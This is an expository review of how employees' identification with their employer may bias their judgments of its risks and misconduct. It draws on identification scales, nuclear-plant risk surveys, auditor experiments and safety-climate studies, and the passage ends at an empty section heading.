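# Organizational identification and how employees judge their own employer's risks and misconduct

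## What organizational identification is and how it is measured

Organizational identification is the degree to which people feel at one with their employer and define themselves by belonging to it. Management scholars have studied it mainly because it benefits employers, since people who identify with a firm tend to stay and work hard. It also matters to regulators, board members, outside evaluators and journalists, who often have to decide how far to trust what employees say about their own employer. Employees know things about a firm that outsiders do not, but if they see the firm as part of themselves, they may be as biased about it as people are about themselves. An engineer who tells an inspector that her plant is safe may be reporting what she has seen, protecting something she feels part of, or both, and the inspector cannot tell which from her answer alone.

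### Why criticism of the firm can feel personal

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, described social identification as a perception of oneness with a group of people, and treated the employer as one such group. Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994), in *Organizational Images and Member Identification*, defined it more specifically. A member identifies with an organization to the extent that she believes the traits she sees in it also describe her. For example, she identifies with her firm if she thinks that both she and the firm are unusually honest in the same way. The firm need not be honest, because the definition depends only on her beliefs.

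Both accounts draw on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed. Tajfel started from the idea that part of people's self-concept comes from knowing they belong to certain groups, together with the value and emotion they attach to belonging. People generally want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with other groups. An attack on a firm lowers its standing, which employees who identify with the firm see as partly their own.

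Dutton and colleagues illustrate this with the oil company Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. Angry customers sent cut-up, oil-soaked credit cards to Exxon's credit card center, whose staff had nothing to do with tankers. In another case, the press was attacking the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey over its treatment of homeless people in its bus terminal. One employee described how a colleague who ran a road tunnel had to answer for the terminal at a neighborhood cookout.

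People who identify with a firm may not always defend it. Dutton and colleagues quote a newspaper that described Exxon employees as questioning their faith in the company, and conclude that identification can bring shame and embarrassment as well as pride. An ashamed employee might deny the problem, keep quiet about it, or press the firm to fix it. Tajfel and Turner were also more cautious about bias than later summaries sometimes suggest. They expected hostility toward outsiders only where people identify strongly with their own group, the two groups compare or compete, and the other group matters to their own group's status.

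Scholars still disagree about how broadly to define organizational identification. In *Identification in Organizations*, Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008) define its core as seeing oneself as a member, valuing that membership, and having feelings about it. In their view, people who identify with a firm usually share its values and goals but need not, and behavior is a likely result of identification rather than part of it. Emotion has since taken a larger place in the concept. *Cognitive and Affective Identification* reported three studies and introduced separate measures for thinking of oneself as a member and for feeling good about it. The measure of feeling improved predictions of commitment and of helpful behavior at work.

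In *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael looked back after 35 years and wrote that they would now give more attention to emotion and to targets of identification other than the organization, which "often matter even more". The second change affects how to read an employee's testimony. A chemist may identify more with chemistry than with the chemical company, and where the standards of the two conflict, a strong professional identity could make her testimony about the company harsher.

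### What identification is not

People most easily confuse identification with commitment. According to Ashforth and colleagues, a committed employee has a positive attitude toward a firm she sees as separate from herself, while an employee who identifies with the firm sees it as part of who she is. A committed employee can therefore transfer her commitment to a new employer fairly easily, and she is somewhat insulated from the firm's troubles. This fits a 2006 study by Herrbach, which they cite, where identification was associated with negative emotional experiences and commitment was not.

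Trust in management, job satisfaction and a financial stake are further from identification, but all of them can produce a kind word about the firm. Suppose that five people work for one pesticide manufacturer:

- The toxicologist identifies with the firm. She says "we" when she talks about it, and a hostile newspaper story ruins her day. But her work bores her, she thinks the directors are fools, she owns no shares and she is applying for jobs elsewhere.
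- The accountant is committed. He wishes the firm well and means to stay, as he would at any decent employer, and the newspaper story leaves him unmoved.
- The temporary receptionist trusts management. She believes what the directors tell her, and she will be gone by spring without regret.
- The driver likes his route and his hours, and gives no thought to the firm that pays him.
- The sales manager has stock options worth more than her house. She would leave tomorrow if she could cash them in.

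Any of the five might tell an inspector that the firm handles its products carefully. Buying out the sales manager's options would remove her reason for saying so, but not the toxicologist's.

Ashforth and colleagues report that measures of identification and commitment often correlate strongly, though statistical tests can distinguish them. The questionnaires also overlap. One widely used commitment survey includes a statement about feeling that the organization's problems are one's own, which is close to the definition of identification. It therefore helps to read the questions a study used before relying on the name it gives its measure.

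### The six-item scale

The most common questionnaire comes from Mael and Ashforth's *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992). They surveyed 297 alumni of an all-male religious college, not employees. Later researchers replaced the college with an employer, a store brand or a nation. For example, Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues asked 523 Chileans about Chile in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* (2026). Respondents rate their agreement with six statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the answers. The table paraphrases the statements for an employer and shows an invented respondent's answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

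| Statement, in paraphrase | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Criticism of my employer feels like an insult to me | 4 |
| I care a good deal about how other people see my employer | 5 |
| I say "we", not "they", when I talk about my employer | 5 |
| When my employer succeeds, I succeed | 3 |
| Praise for my employer feels like praise for me | 3 |
| Bad press about my employer would embarrass me | 4 |

Her answers add up to 24, so her score is 4.0, which means little without other scores to compare it with. If her colleagues average 3.2 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 0.8, her score is one standard deviation above the average. That is higher than roughly 84% of her colleagues' scores if the scores follow a bell curve.

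Answers to the different items are reasonably consistent. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers rise and fall together. Landabur and colleagues found an alpha of 0.87, and *The impact of value-based leadership on employee innovative behavior* reports 0.88 for a sample of employees. In Chile, a single underlying trait fit the answers well, although one of the standard fit indices missed its conventional cut-off. The praise item was most strongly related to that trait there, and the item about other people's opinions was least strongly related.

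Even a consistent scale may have wording that doesn't suit everyone. In the interviews behind *Employees' experiences of personal and collective work-identity*, several employees expected to take offence if someone slandered their organization, and one compared it to slander of a family member. Yet most said they would not take praise of the organization as a personal compliment. People like these would score lower than their attachment might warrant. Some researchers shorten the scale. *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors* left out the two items about success and praise, so its four-item scores are not quite comparable with scores from all six.

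How strongly people identify also depends on the circumstances in which they are asked. Ashforth and colleagues describe an experiment in which school teachers identified more strongly with their occupation when they expected a comparison with kindergarten educators, and more strongly with their own organization when they expected a comparison with teachers from other types of school. An evaluator who opens an interview by mentioning a rival firm could conceivably have the same effect. Laboratory experiments often use such cues to make participants identify with a group they have only just heard of, and the feeling fades when the session ends. Ashforth and colleagues call this situated identification and contrast it with deep identification, in which a person has built the organization into a lasting self-concept. Results about situated identification may not apply to someone who has spent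 fifteen years at a firm.

Four of the six statements concern outsiders' opinions of the firm, and none concerns whether it is safe, honest or well run. A high score therefore shows that the employee takes the firm's reputation personally, but not whether her picture of the firm is distorted.

### Noticing, believing, saying and doing

An outsider usually hears only what an employee says. The employee must first notice something and form a belief about it, and after speaking she may or may not act. Identification could affect any of these steps, and not necessarily in the same way.

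An engineer at a plant with a corroding valve may walk past it every day without noticing it. She may notice it and sincerely conclude that it will hold. She may privately expect it to fail but tell the inspector that it is fine. Or she may tell the inspector the truth and keep running the line at full pressure. A promise of confidentiality will not help in the first two cases, because she has nothing to hide, but it might help a good deal in the third. In the fourth, the inspector would be wrong to infer from her conduct that she sees no danger.

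Research measures can also miss what employees believe or feel. A survey about a hazard records how dangerous employees say it is, while a count of internal complaints records what they do, and they may have many reasons other than ignorance for not complaining. Ashforth and colleagues make a similar point about identification, noting that factors such as situational pressure, competing loyalties and concern for appearances can keep feelings from turning into behavior. Their example is an accountant who falsifies the books under pressure from her manager and against her own principles. Someone who saw only the books would misjudge what she believes. Identification scores are also self-reported, so a person anxious to look loyal can inflate theirs.

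### How to read a correlation

Most findings about identification are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together in a straight-line relationship. When both measures are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the best prediction of one is *r* times the other.

Suppose that identification correlates at *r* = 0.14 with how favorably employees rate some aspect of their firm. The respondent in the table is one standard deviation above average in identification, so her predicted rating is 0.14 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 56th percentile of staff. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, that difference is about a tenth of a point. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with identification, which is about 2%. The rest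 is associated with other things, which may include the actual state of the firm.

A correlation of this size is almost useless for predicting a single employee's rating. If both measures follow bell curves, someone above average in identification has about a 54% chance of also being above average in the rating, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation can matter more for a whole workforce. Averaging a thousand answers cancels out random errors but not a bias that employees share, so a larger survey doesn't reduce that bias. A correlation also summarizes the relationship as a straight line, which can hide one that is flat for most people and steep among the few who identify most strongly.

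Measurement error pulls correlations toward zero. If both questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 0.18 between the underlying traits, which is still small.

The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of causation, which is perhaps the more serious difficulty. Dutton and colleagues argue that people identify more with an organization they find attractive, and that identifying with it makes them find it still more attractive. Employees of a careful firm may identify with it because it is careful, in which case their praise would correlate with identification and still be accurate.

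### Benefits and harms

Identification has considerable documented benefits. *Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Lee, Park and Koo, which found that identification had an average correlation of 0.41 with desirable attitudes such as job satisfaction, and 0.29 with desirable behaviors. By the arithmetic above, these correspond to about 17% and 8% of the variation. The benefits that Ashforth and colleagues list include cooperation, effort, help for colleagues under stress, and a readiness to share information. This readiness to share information is a reason not to discount all loyal employees, since the people most attached to a firm may also tell their colleagues the most about what is going on inside it.

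Conroy and colleagues wrote their review because they thought the field had grown too optimistic. They collected evidence for six kinds of harm from high identification: unethical behavior, resistance to organizational change, lower performance, conflict between people, negative emotions and reduced well-being. Some of these harm the employee but have little bearing on whether what she says about her employer is true. Unethical behavior most concerns an outsider because it can include lies and other acts meant to benefit the firm.

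Ashforth and colleagues summarize a 1998 paper by Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks that suggests further harms bearing on testimony. The paper concerns "overidentification", in which a person's sense of self rests almost entirely on the organization. Such a person may trust other members automatically, see less need to step in when they behave questionably, suppress doubts that ought to be voiced, and lose the ability to ask whether the organization is acting ethically. A closely related risk is moral disengagement, which means excusing wrongdoing without self-reproach. Dukerich and her co-authors suggested these problems more than they demonstrated them, and they had in mind an extreme that most employees presumably never reach.

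Conroy and colleagues find that whether identification leads to harm depends on the person, including their morality and other identifications, and on the situation, including the nature of the work and whether something threatens the identity the employee draws from the firm. An official inquiry or a critical news story could well be such a threat, so employees who identify strongly may find it hardest to give a candid account when people most need one.

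## Weighing an employee's estimate of the employer's dangers

Suppose a reactor operator puts the chance of a serious accident at her plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, and people in the nearest town put it at 1 in 100. She may be closer to the truth because she knows how the plant works. She may also have talked herself into the lower figure because she goes there every morning and thinks of the plant as partly hers. An outsider therefore risks losing good information by discounting her estimate for loyalty, and risks repeating a mistake by accepting it.

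### How a worker might choose not to be afraid

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, explained why a sensible person might underestimate a danger she faces every day. Cognitive dissonance is the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I took a job that could kill me". Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, for instance by choosing which sources of information to attend to, and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarizes the result, workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, later persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and then don't buy safety equipment.

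Akerlof and Dickens's model has two periods. In the first, a worker in a hazardous job has no way to protect herself. She settles on an estimate of the chance of an accident, which may be lower than the true chance. The higher her estimate, the more fear she lives with. In the second period, safety equipment becomes available, and she buys it only if her estimate makes it seem worth the price. She foresees this when she settles on her estimate, so she weighs the fear she can avoid now against the worse decision she will make later.

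These numbers are illustrative. An accident would cost the worker $100,000, and its true chance in the second year is 5%, so going unprotected costs her $5,000 on average. The equipment costs $3,000 and removes the danger, so it is worth buying. But she will buy it only if she believes the chance is at least 3%, because below that the expected loss looks smaller than the price. The table compares three beliefs, assuming that each percentage point of danger she believes in causes fear in the first year that is as bad for her as losing either $1,000 or $500.

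| Her belief | What happens in year two | Total cost if fear costs $1,000 a point | Total cost if fear costs $500 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No equipment; expected loss of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 3% | Buys equipment for $3,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 5% (true) | Buys equipment for $3,000 | $8,000 | $5,500 |

If fear troubles her a lot, she does best to believe that there is no danger, even though she then goes without equipment worth buying. If it troubles her only a little, she does best to believe 3%. Believing the true figure is never best, because the two points above 3% add fear without changing what she buys. The model therefore predicts that even a worker who protects herself properly will underestimate the danger. Akerlof and Dickens also used it to argue for safety laws. If the law makes her buy the equipment, she can believe what she likes and pays only $3,000, which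 is less than any total in the table.

The price of the remedy matters too. If the equipment cost $1,000, she would buy it even if she believed the danger was just 1%, and her total would be $2,000 even at the higher price of fear. Denial benefits her most when a remedy is expensive or doesn't exist. If real workers behave like this, an inspector should be most wary of employees' estimates of dangers they can do little about.

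The original model leaves out identification, but it is easy to add. For an employee who identifies with the firm, believing that it is dangerous also means thinking worse of something she regards as part of herself. Suppose this adds $300 a point to a fear cost of $500 a point. Believing 3% now costs her $5,400 in total, so she switches to believing 0%. If it added only $150 a point, believing 3% would cost $4,950 and she would keep that belief. Identification might therefore have a large effect on a few employees and none on most, which an average correlation would hide.

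The worker in the example has a strong reason to avoid a large mistake, since she is the one who gets hurt. An employee whose firm endangers only people downstream has much less reason, because a mistake would do her almost no harm. She may still dislike the thought of working for a firm that poisons a river, and so be inclined to believe that hers doesn't. By this logic, an employee's estimate of the danger to others may be less reliable than her estimate of the danger to herself.

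Whether real employees form their beliefs this way is a separate question, and most of the direct evidence on it comes from surveys.

### Surveys at nuclear power plants

In 1991 Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg published a survey of 236 employees from ten professional groups at two Swedish nuclear plants. On average, the employees rated the radiation risks of their jobs about as high as a range of other risks. Most were satisfied with safety measures at work, though temporary workers from outside contractors were more often dissatisfied. Employees who knew less about radiation perceived larger risks. General anxiety did not correlate with how risky employees thought the work was, so a calm temperament doesn't seem to explain the low ratings.

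Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear plant, using questions that earlier researchers had put to the public and to industrial workers. The employees thought nuclear plants safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the public did. They did not rate the overall risks of their work higher than employees of other industrial companies rated theirs. Employees who thought an accident more likely were also less committed to the organization.

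This last result could arise because attachment to an employer lowers people's estimates of its dangers, or because fear of an accident weakens attachment. The comparison with the public is no easier to interpret, because it shows that the two groups disagree but not which is wrong. The public could be exaggerating the danger while the employees have it about right, or both could be wrong in opposite directions.

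Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995) reported a further analysis, evidently of the same 428 employees, in *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*. They found that perceived nuclear risk and commitment were both most closely related to employees' appraisals of top management. Employees who trusted top management and were satisfied with it tended to think the plant was safer and to accept the organization's goals and values.

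These surveys measured commitment and trust rather than identification, and the three may not have the same effect. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, compared identification and commitment among auditors. Auditors who identified with a client were less objective about it, while those who were committed to a client, meaning they felt responsible for it and dedicated to it, were more objective. Reactor operators may differ from auditors in this respect, but if they don't, the committed employees in the nuclear survey could have given the most credible estimates.

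### Other reasons for a low estimate

Employees may give low estimates because they know more. The Swedish finding that less informed employees perceived larger risks fits this explanation, although the employer usually provides the training and may pass on its own confidence along with the technical knowledge. Insiders may also hear more bad news. In Burt's (2014) *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, 85 office employees imagined weaknesses in their own company's financial controls. They were more willing to tell an internal auditor than an external one, particularly about severe weaknesses. A low estimate deserves more weight when the employee giving it has heard the bad news.

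Ordinary workers seem to notice how dangerous their jobs are. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which the share who called their jobs dangerous rose with the injury rate of their industry. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% called their jobs dangerous. This pattern would be hard to explain if workers in dangerous industries commonly denied the danger altogether, but they could still be denying part of it. If all workers underestimated the danger by half, those in the riskiest industries would still report the most. The study also concerned injuries that happen often enough for people to learn from them, unlike reactor meltdowns.

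Worried people may also leave, or never apply. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, a study of how workers respond to hazard information, describes people who take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them at work, and quit if the wage doesn't make up for what they learn. Such departures alone can lower the average estimate among those who stay. Suppose a plant hires 100 engineers, half of whom think the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% and half 5%, for an average of 3%. Over the next few years, 5 of the calm engineers and 30 of the worried ones leave. The average among the remaining 65 is 2.2%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the worried engineers were right, a survey of the staff is now less accurate, even if everyone who remains answers candidly.

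Trust in management could produce both employees' low estimates of risk and their attachment to the employer. If trust correlates at 0.5 with commitment and −0.5 with perceived risk, and nothing else connects commitment to perceived risk, those two will correlate at −0.25. A researcher who did not measure trust might conclude that commitment makes people complacent. Neidermeyer (2017) reports something similar from a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden. Auditors were less objective when they saw the client's leaders as inspiring, and identification with the client accounted for only part of that effect. Employees' trust in their managers may be well founded, in which case it is a reasonable guide to how safe the plant is.

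Safe workplaces may strengthen identification, because people may find it hard to feel attached to an organization that exposes them to harm. If so, the employees who identify most strongly may tend to face the least danger, and their low estimates of risk may be correct. But a survey that relies on employees' own reports of hazards could show the same pattern if identification made them overlook hazards.

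Several of these explanations could hold at the same plant, and a one-time survey can't separate them. Having people with different attachments judge the same facts would help.

### Auditors who judge the same facts

Research on auditors comes closer to that test. External auditors work for an accounting firm and check its clients' accounts. Internal auditors usually work for the company whose procedures they check. Researchers can give both groups the same file, or ask auditors who differ in their attachments how they would settle the same dispute with a client.

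Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practicing auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position, while those who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, predicted the same harm, and their results from 141 Swedish auditors outside the four largest accounting firms were consistent with that prediction. They also linked identification to other acts that lower audit quality.

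Both studies support the idea that identification biases judgment, but external auditors are not employees of the client. Internal auditors are employees, so they offer a more direct comparison, but the findings on them conflict. According to Burt, a 2011 study of company records by Bedard and Graham found that internal auditors typically classified weaknesses in financial controls as less severe than external auditors did. *The effects of employer and client identification* (Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell, 2012) reports an experiment in which internal auditors were no more lenient than external auditors. Burt describes this result in one place as showing that internal auditors may be less lenient, and in another as showing no overall difference between the two groups.

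Burt then ran his own experiment with 83 internal and 34 external auditors. They rated the severity of four weaknesses in a company's financial controls on a seven-point scale. He told about half of the internal auditors that the weaknesses were in their own organization and the rest that the weaknesses were in a newly acquired sister division. Before rating them, some internal auditors read their profession's code of ethics, while the others read an unrelated news article. The external auditors rated the same weaknesses in a client.

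Among internal auditors who had not read the code, those judging their own organization rated the weaknesses about 0.3 points less severe than those judging the sister division. Bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the evidence for it is weak. If identity made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and Burt had set his threshold at 2.5% because he was making more than one comparison. The gap between these auditors and the external auditors was similar in size and statistically weaker. *The Impact of Organizational Identity and Professional Norm Salience*, a later conference abstract on the same question, reports the leniency without these caveats.

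Reading the code reversed the result. Internal auditors who had read it rated weaknesses in their own organization about 0.4 points more severe than those in the sister division. They also rated their own organization's weaknesses as more severe than the external auditors did. They may have overcorrected, or thinking about professional duties may lead a loyal auditor to see a hidden weakness as a threat to the firm and want it fixed. The instructions barely changed identification, so the experiment was a weak test of its effects. When Burt asked how far the auditors' values overlapped with the organization's, the two groups averaged 4.6 and 4.3 out of 7.

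More recent work suggests that it matters whether a person identifies with a company through its managers or through someone else. *Management's Reporting Motives and the Leniency of Auditors' Internal Control Evaluations* (2023) compared external auditors, in-house internal auditors and outsourced internal auditors. The external auditors were more lenient when the client's managers had less selfish motives, apparently because they identified with the client through its managers. The managers' motives had no detectable effect on in-house auditors. In-house and outsourced internal auditors identified with the company to a similar degree on average, yet the outsourced ones were more lenient. An outsider therefore can't tell from a high identification score how much to discount a person's judgment.

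Even in-house auditors may hesitate to judge their superiors, though. In an experiment reported in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency (2018)*, internal auditors were less likely to call a problem a material weakness, a label for the most serious faults, if it concerned senior management's attitude toward honesty and control (the "tone at the top") than if it concerned a specific process. The auditors may have been protecting their managers, or they may have found a bad attitude harder to prove than a process fault such as a missing signature.

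Auditors have professional codes and training in skepticism, and they expect others to review their work. Employees without these safeguards might show more bias than the experiments found. Their bias might also differ in kind, because rating a weakness on paper is different from living with a hazard for years.

### Telling bias from knowledge

An outsider should find out what an employee's estimate measures before checking it. In the Swedish survey, employees who stressed consequences when they defined risk rated risks higher. Two operators could agree on both the chance of an accident and the damage it would do, and still answer "How risky is this plant?" differently. It is better to ask separately for the chance of an accident within a stated period and the damage it would do.

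The most direct way to check an employee's estimate is to compare it with the record of past incidents. In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing an American space shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. If the chance had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers were employees too, so someone who discounted every insider's estimate equally would have rejected the good estimates along with the bad.

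A clean safety record is much weaker evidence about risk than a bad one. A plant with a 10% yearly risk of a serious accident would still have about a 4% chance of running for 30 years without one. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without an accident rule out, with about 95% confidence, only risks above 3/*n* a year. Supporting an operator's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year in this way would take about 30,000 accident-free years. For rare disasters, it makes more sense to ask her about smaller events that the plant records, such as leaks, failed inspections or emergency shutdowns. If she guesses that the plant had two leaks last year and it logged nine, her estimate of the larger danger is probably too low as well.

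When the records are not enough, outsiders who know as much as the employee can help. Inspectors, insurers' engineers, former employees and staff on loan from another plant may all qualify. The comparison is useful only if they have seen the same evidence as the employee, so it helps to give both the same documents, as in the auditor experiments. If an equally informed outsider agrees with the employee, knowledge is the more likely explanation for her low estimate. Former employees are particularly useful for finding out whether the worried people have left, but some will have left with a grudge. The Swedish contractors' complaints show why outsiders' knowledge matters. The contractors may have seen problems that permanent staff had stopped noticing, but they may instead have had worse conditions or known less about radiation.

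An outsider can also ask employees to rate other firms. Suppose an engineer at plant A and an engineer at plant B each rate the danger at both plants from 1 to 10.

| | Danger at plant A | Danger at plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at plant A | 2 | 5 |
| Engineer at plant B | 4 | 3 |

With only the first engineer's answers, nobody could tell whether plant A is safer or she is partial to it. The second engineer's answers help separate the two. On average, plant A comes out one point safer, and each engineer rates her own plant two points safer than the other engineer does. If both know both plants equally well, that two-point gap looks like partiality. If they don't, it may come from unfamiliarity, because people who know less about a hazard may fear it more. An engineer from a third plant who has worked at both could help settle which explanation is right. She could not correct a bias shared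 by the whole industry, and the difference between how nuclear employees and the public judge the danger might reflect such a bias.

Even a rough idea of the bias can help an outsider weigh what an employee says. Suppose that one plant in five has a serious fault. Detached employees call a faulty plant safe 20% of the time and a sound plant safe 95% of the time. For loyal employees, the figures are 60% and 99%. The following calculation uses these invented numbers and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

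| What the outsider hears | Chance that the plant has a serious fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| A detached employee calls it safe | 5% |
| A loyal employee calls it safe | 13% |
| A detached employee calls it dangerous | 80% |
| A loyal employee calls it dangerous | 91% |

The loyal employee's reassurance still lowers the estimated chance of a fault by about a third. Her warning is stronger evidence than the detached employee's, because the example assumes that she hardly ever gives one about a sound plant. However, someone who identifies strongly with a firm and feels betrayed by it might raise false alarms more readily than anyone else.

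## Reading a favourable safety-culture survey

Few outsiders get to question employees individually. A company is more likely to give them a survey result, such as an average staff rating of 4.2 out of 5 for safety. The average doesn't show who answered or who disagreed.

### How answers become a score

Most "safety culture" surveys measure safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much the firm prioritizes safety. Safety culture is the wider set of practices and beliefs behind that perception, and is harder to measure with a questionnaire. The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire for factory workers. Its topics included management's attitude to safety, the pace of work, and whether safe conduct helped workers get promoted.

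Zohar and Luria, in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005), used a later version with 3,952 production workers at 36 factories. Workers rated 16 statements about top management from 1 to 5, such as whether it reacts quickly when someone reports a hazard. They rated another 16 about their direct supervisor. The statements are about priorities because safety competes with speed and cost. Every firm has safety rules, but if a supervisor tells the team to skip them whenever production falls behind, they learn that speed comes first.

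Each worker's score is the average of her ratings. A team's score averages its members' ratings of their supervisor, and a plant's score averages all its workers' ratings of top management. Researchers first check that colleagues roughly agree, since an average of 3 means little if half the staff answered 1 and half answered 5. The usual index compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if people answered at random. It is 1 when everyone agrees, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.70. In the factories the median was 0.84 for plants and 0.80 for teams. Zohar and Luria point out that the index can overstate agreement because people tend to use only part of the scale.

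Agreement isn't accuracy, though. Colleagues who all feel at one with the firm could agree on a picture that is too kind to it.

The wording may also push scores up. Zohar and Luria dropped negatively worded statements about bad practice from their supervisor questionnaire because workers were reluctant to answer them. With only favorable statements left, anyone who ticks "agree" out of habit or politeness raises the score. Their survey was otherwise unusually careful. The researchers handed out anonymous forms and collected them on the spot, management could not find out who had taken part, and 88% of workers responded. A survey run by an employer's own human resources department may have none of these protections.

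### Whether loyal employees give higher ratings

The little direct evidence on how identification affects safety ratings is correlational. *Organizational identification moderates the effects of perceived COVID‐19 safety climate* (Hubert, Abdel Hadi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 709 employees in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2022. Employees rated how well their organization had protected staff during the pandemic and how strongly they identified with it. The two measures correlated at 0.59. An employee one standard deviation above average in identification would be expected to rate her organization about 0.6 points above average on the six-point scale.

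That is a strong relationship, but here too careful employers may have earned their staff's attachment. The employees came from an online panel rather than a single firm, so they were mostly rating different employers. They also answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so their mood could have affected both sets of answers.

The same data weakly suggest that the ratings did not only reflect how careful the firms were. If employees who identified strongly with their employer simply worked in safer places, we might expect them to take more precautions at work. But their identification was almost unrelated to the precautions they reported taking at work (correlations of −0.06 and −0.04). This is a weak test, because the safety ratings were barely related to those precautions either.

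The other direct study, *Social identity, safety climate and self-reported accidents among construction workers* (2017), surveyed 478 workers building two hospitals in Denmark. They identified more with their own work group than with the construction site. Identification was related to safety ratings at both levels, and more closely for the work group. Some of the group questions were about whether workers and their colleagues jointly kept the workplace tidy. Loyalty seems most likely to inflate ratings on questions like these, because workers are grading themselves and their friends. Yet workers who rated their group's safety higher also reported fewer accidents in the previous two weeks, so the ratings may have had some basis in fact. The accident reports came from the same workers, which limits how well they can confirm the ratings.

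A better test would compare colleagues at the same plant, who are rating the same management, and check their ratings against an independent inspection. It would be good evidence of bias if those who identified most with their employer gave higher ratings than their colleagues and were further from the inspector's findings. Neither study did this. Outsiders have reason to suspect that attachment inflates safety scores, but they don't yet know how much to correct for it.

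### How closely scores track safety

Researchers have a better idea of how closely the scores match what happens at a workplace. Zohar and Luria sent a safety inspector to audit each factory within three months of the survey, and observers made seven unannounced visits to each team. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies and separated injuries before a survey from those after it. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared 2,876 employees' answers with records from 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States.

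| Study | What the group's safety score was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zohar and Luria | Inspector's audit of hazards at the plant | 0.46 |
| Zohar and Luria | Share of a team's behavior that observers judged safe | 0.38 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries before the survey | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries after the survey | −0.24 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Unplanned reactor shutdowns, same year | −0.37 |
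| Morrow and colleagues | Unplanned reactor shutdowns, next year | −0.27 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Accidents to workers, same year | 0.01 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Accidents to workers, next year | −0.25 (not statistically significant) |

A negative correlation here means that higher scores go with fewer injuries or shutdowns. The scores are clearly informative, but even the strongest correlation, 0.46, corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation in audit results. With 36 factories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7.

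The pooled results also average over large differences between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between a score and later injuries runs from −0.65 in some settings to 0.18 in others, so in some places a good score may predict nothing. Scores also predicted injuries less well as more time passed after the survey, perhaps because managers, equipment and procedures change, so a favourable survey from three years ago deserves little weight.

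The slightly stronger correlation with past injuries suggests that employees partly base their ratings on accidents they remember, although the difference between −0.29 and −0.24 is too small to be strong evidence. High ratings at a plant that has never had a serious accident may therefore provide little evidence of safety beyond its clean record.

For the same reason, a score that tracks one kind of accident may be a poor guide to another. At the nuclear plants, the overall score correlated more strongly with reactor shutdowns than with injuries to workers. A firm can have few cuts and falls while its most dangerous equipment deteriorates, and vice versa. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied fires, spills and property damage at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer, but the worst incidents were too rare to analyze. None of these studies showed that a survey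 can predict a catastrophe.

Some survey questions are more useful than others. In the survey by Payne and colleagues, sites where employees reported good routine housekeeping had fewer spills and other environmental incidents both in the year before the survey and in the year after. The statement that every health and safety incident is taken seriously and investigated had the highest average score, 4.4 out of 5, but was not significantly correlated with environmental incidents. Employees can see housekeeping for themselves, which may be why their answers about it were informative. The researchers calculated 96 correlations with environmental incidents and found seven that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five. But all seven involved just three of the twelve statements, and four involved housekeeping, which looks less like chance.

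The nuclear survey shows a similar contrast between how employees rated themselves and how they rated others. Employees gave their own responsibility for safety an average of 6.5 out of 7, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the number of inspection findings that pointed to wider problems at the plant. They rated management's commitment to safety lowest, at 5.1, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.44 with the same findings. Beus and colleagues also found that perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries. An outsider should therefore look at what employees think of their managers before looking at the overall score, which the more flattering answers can raise.

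### How a good average can mislead

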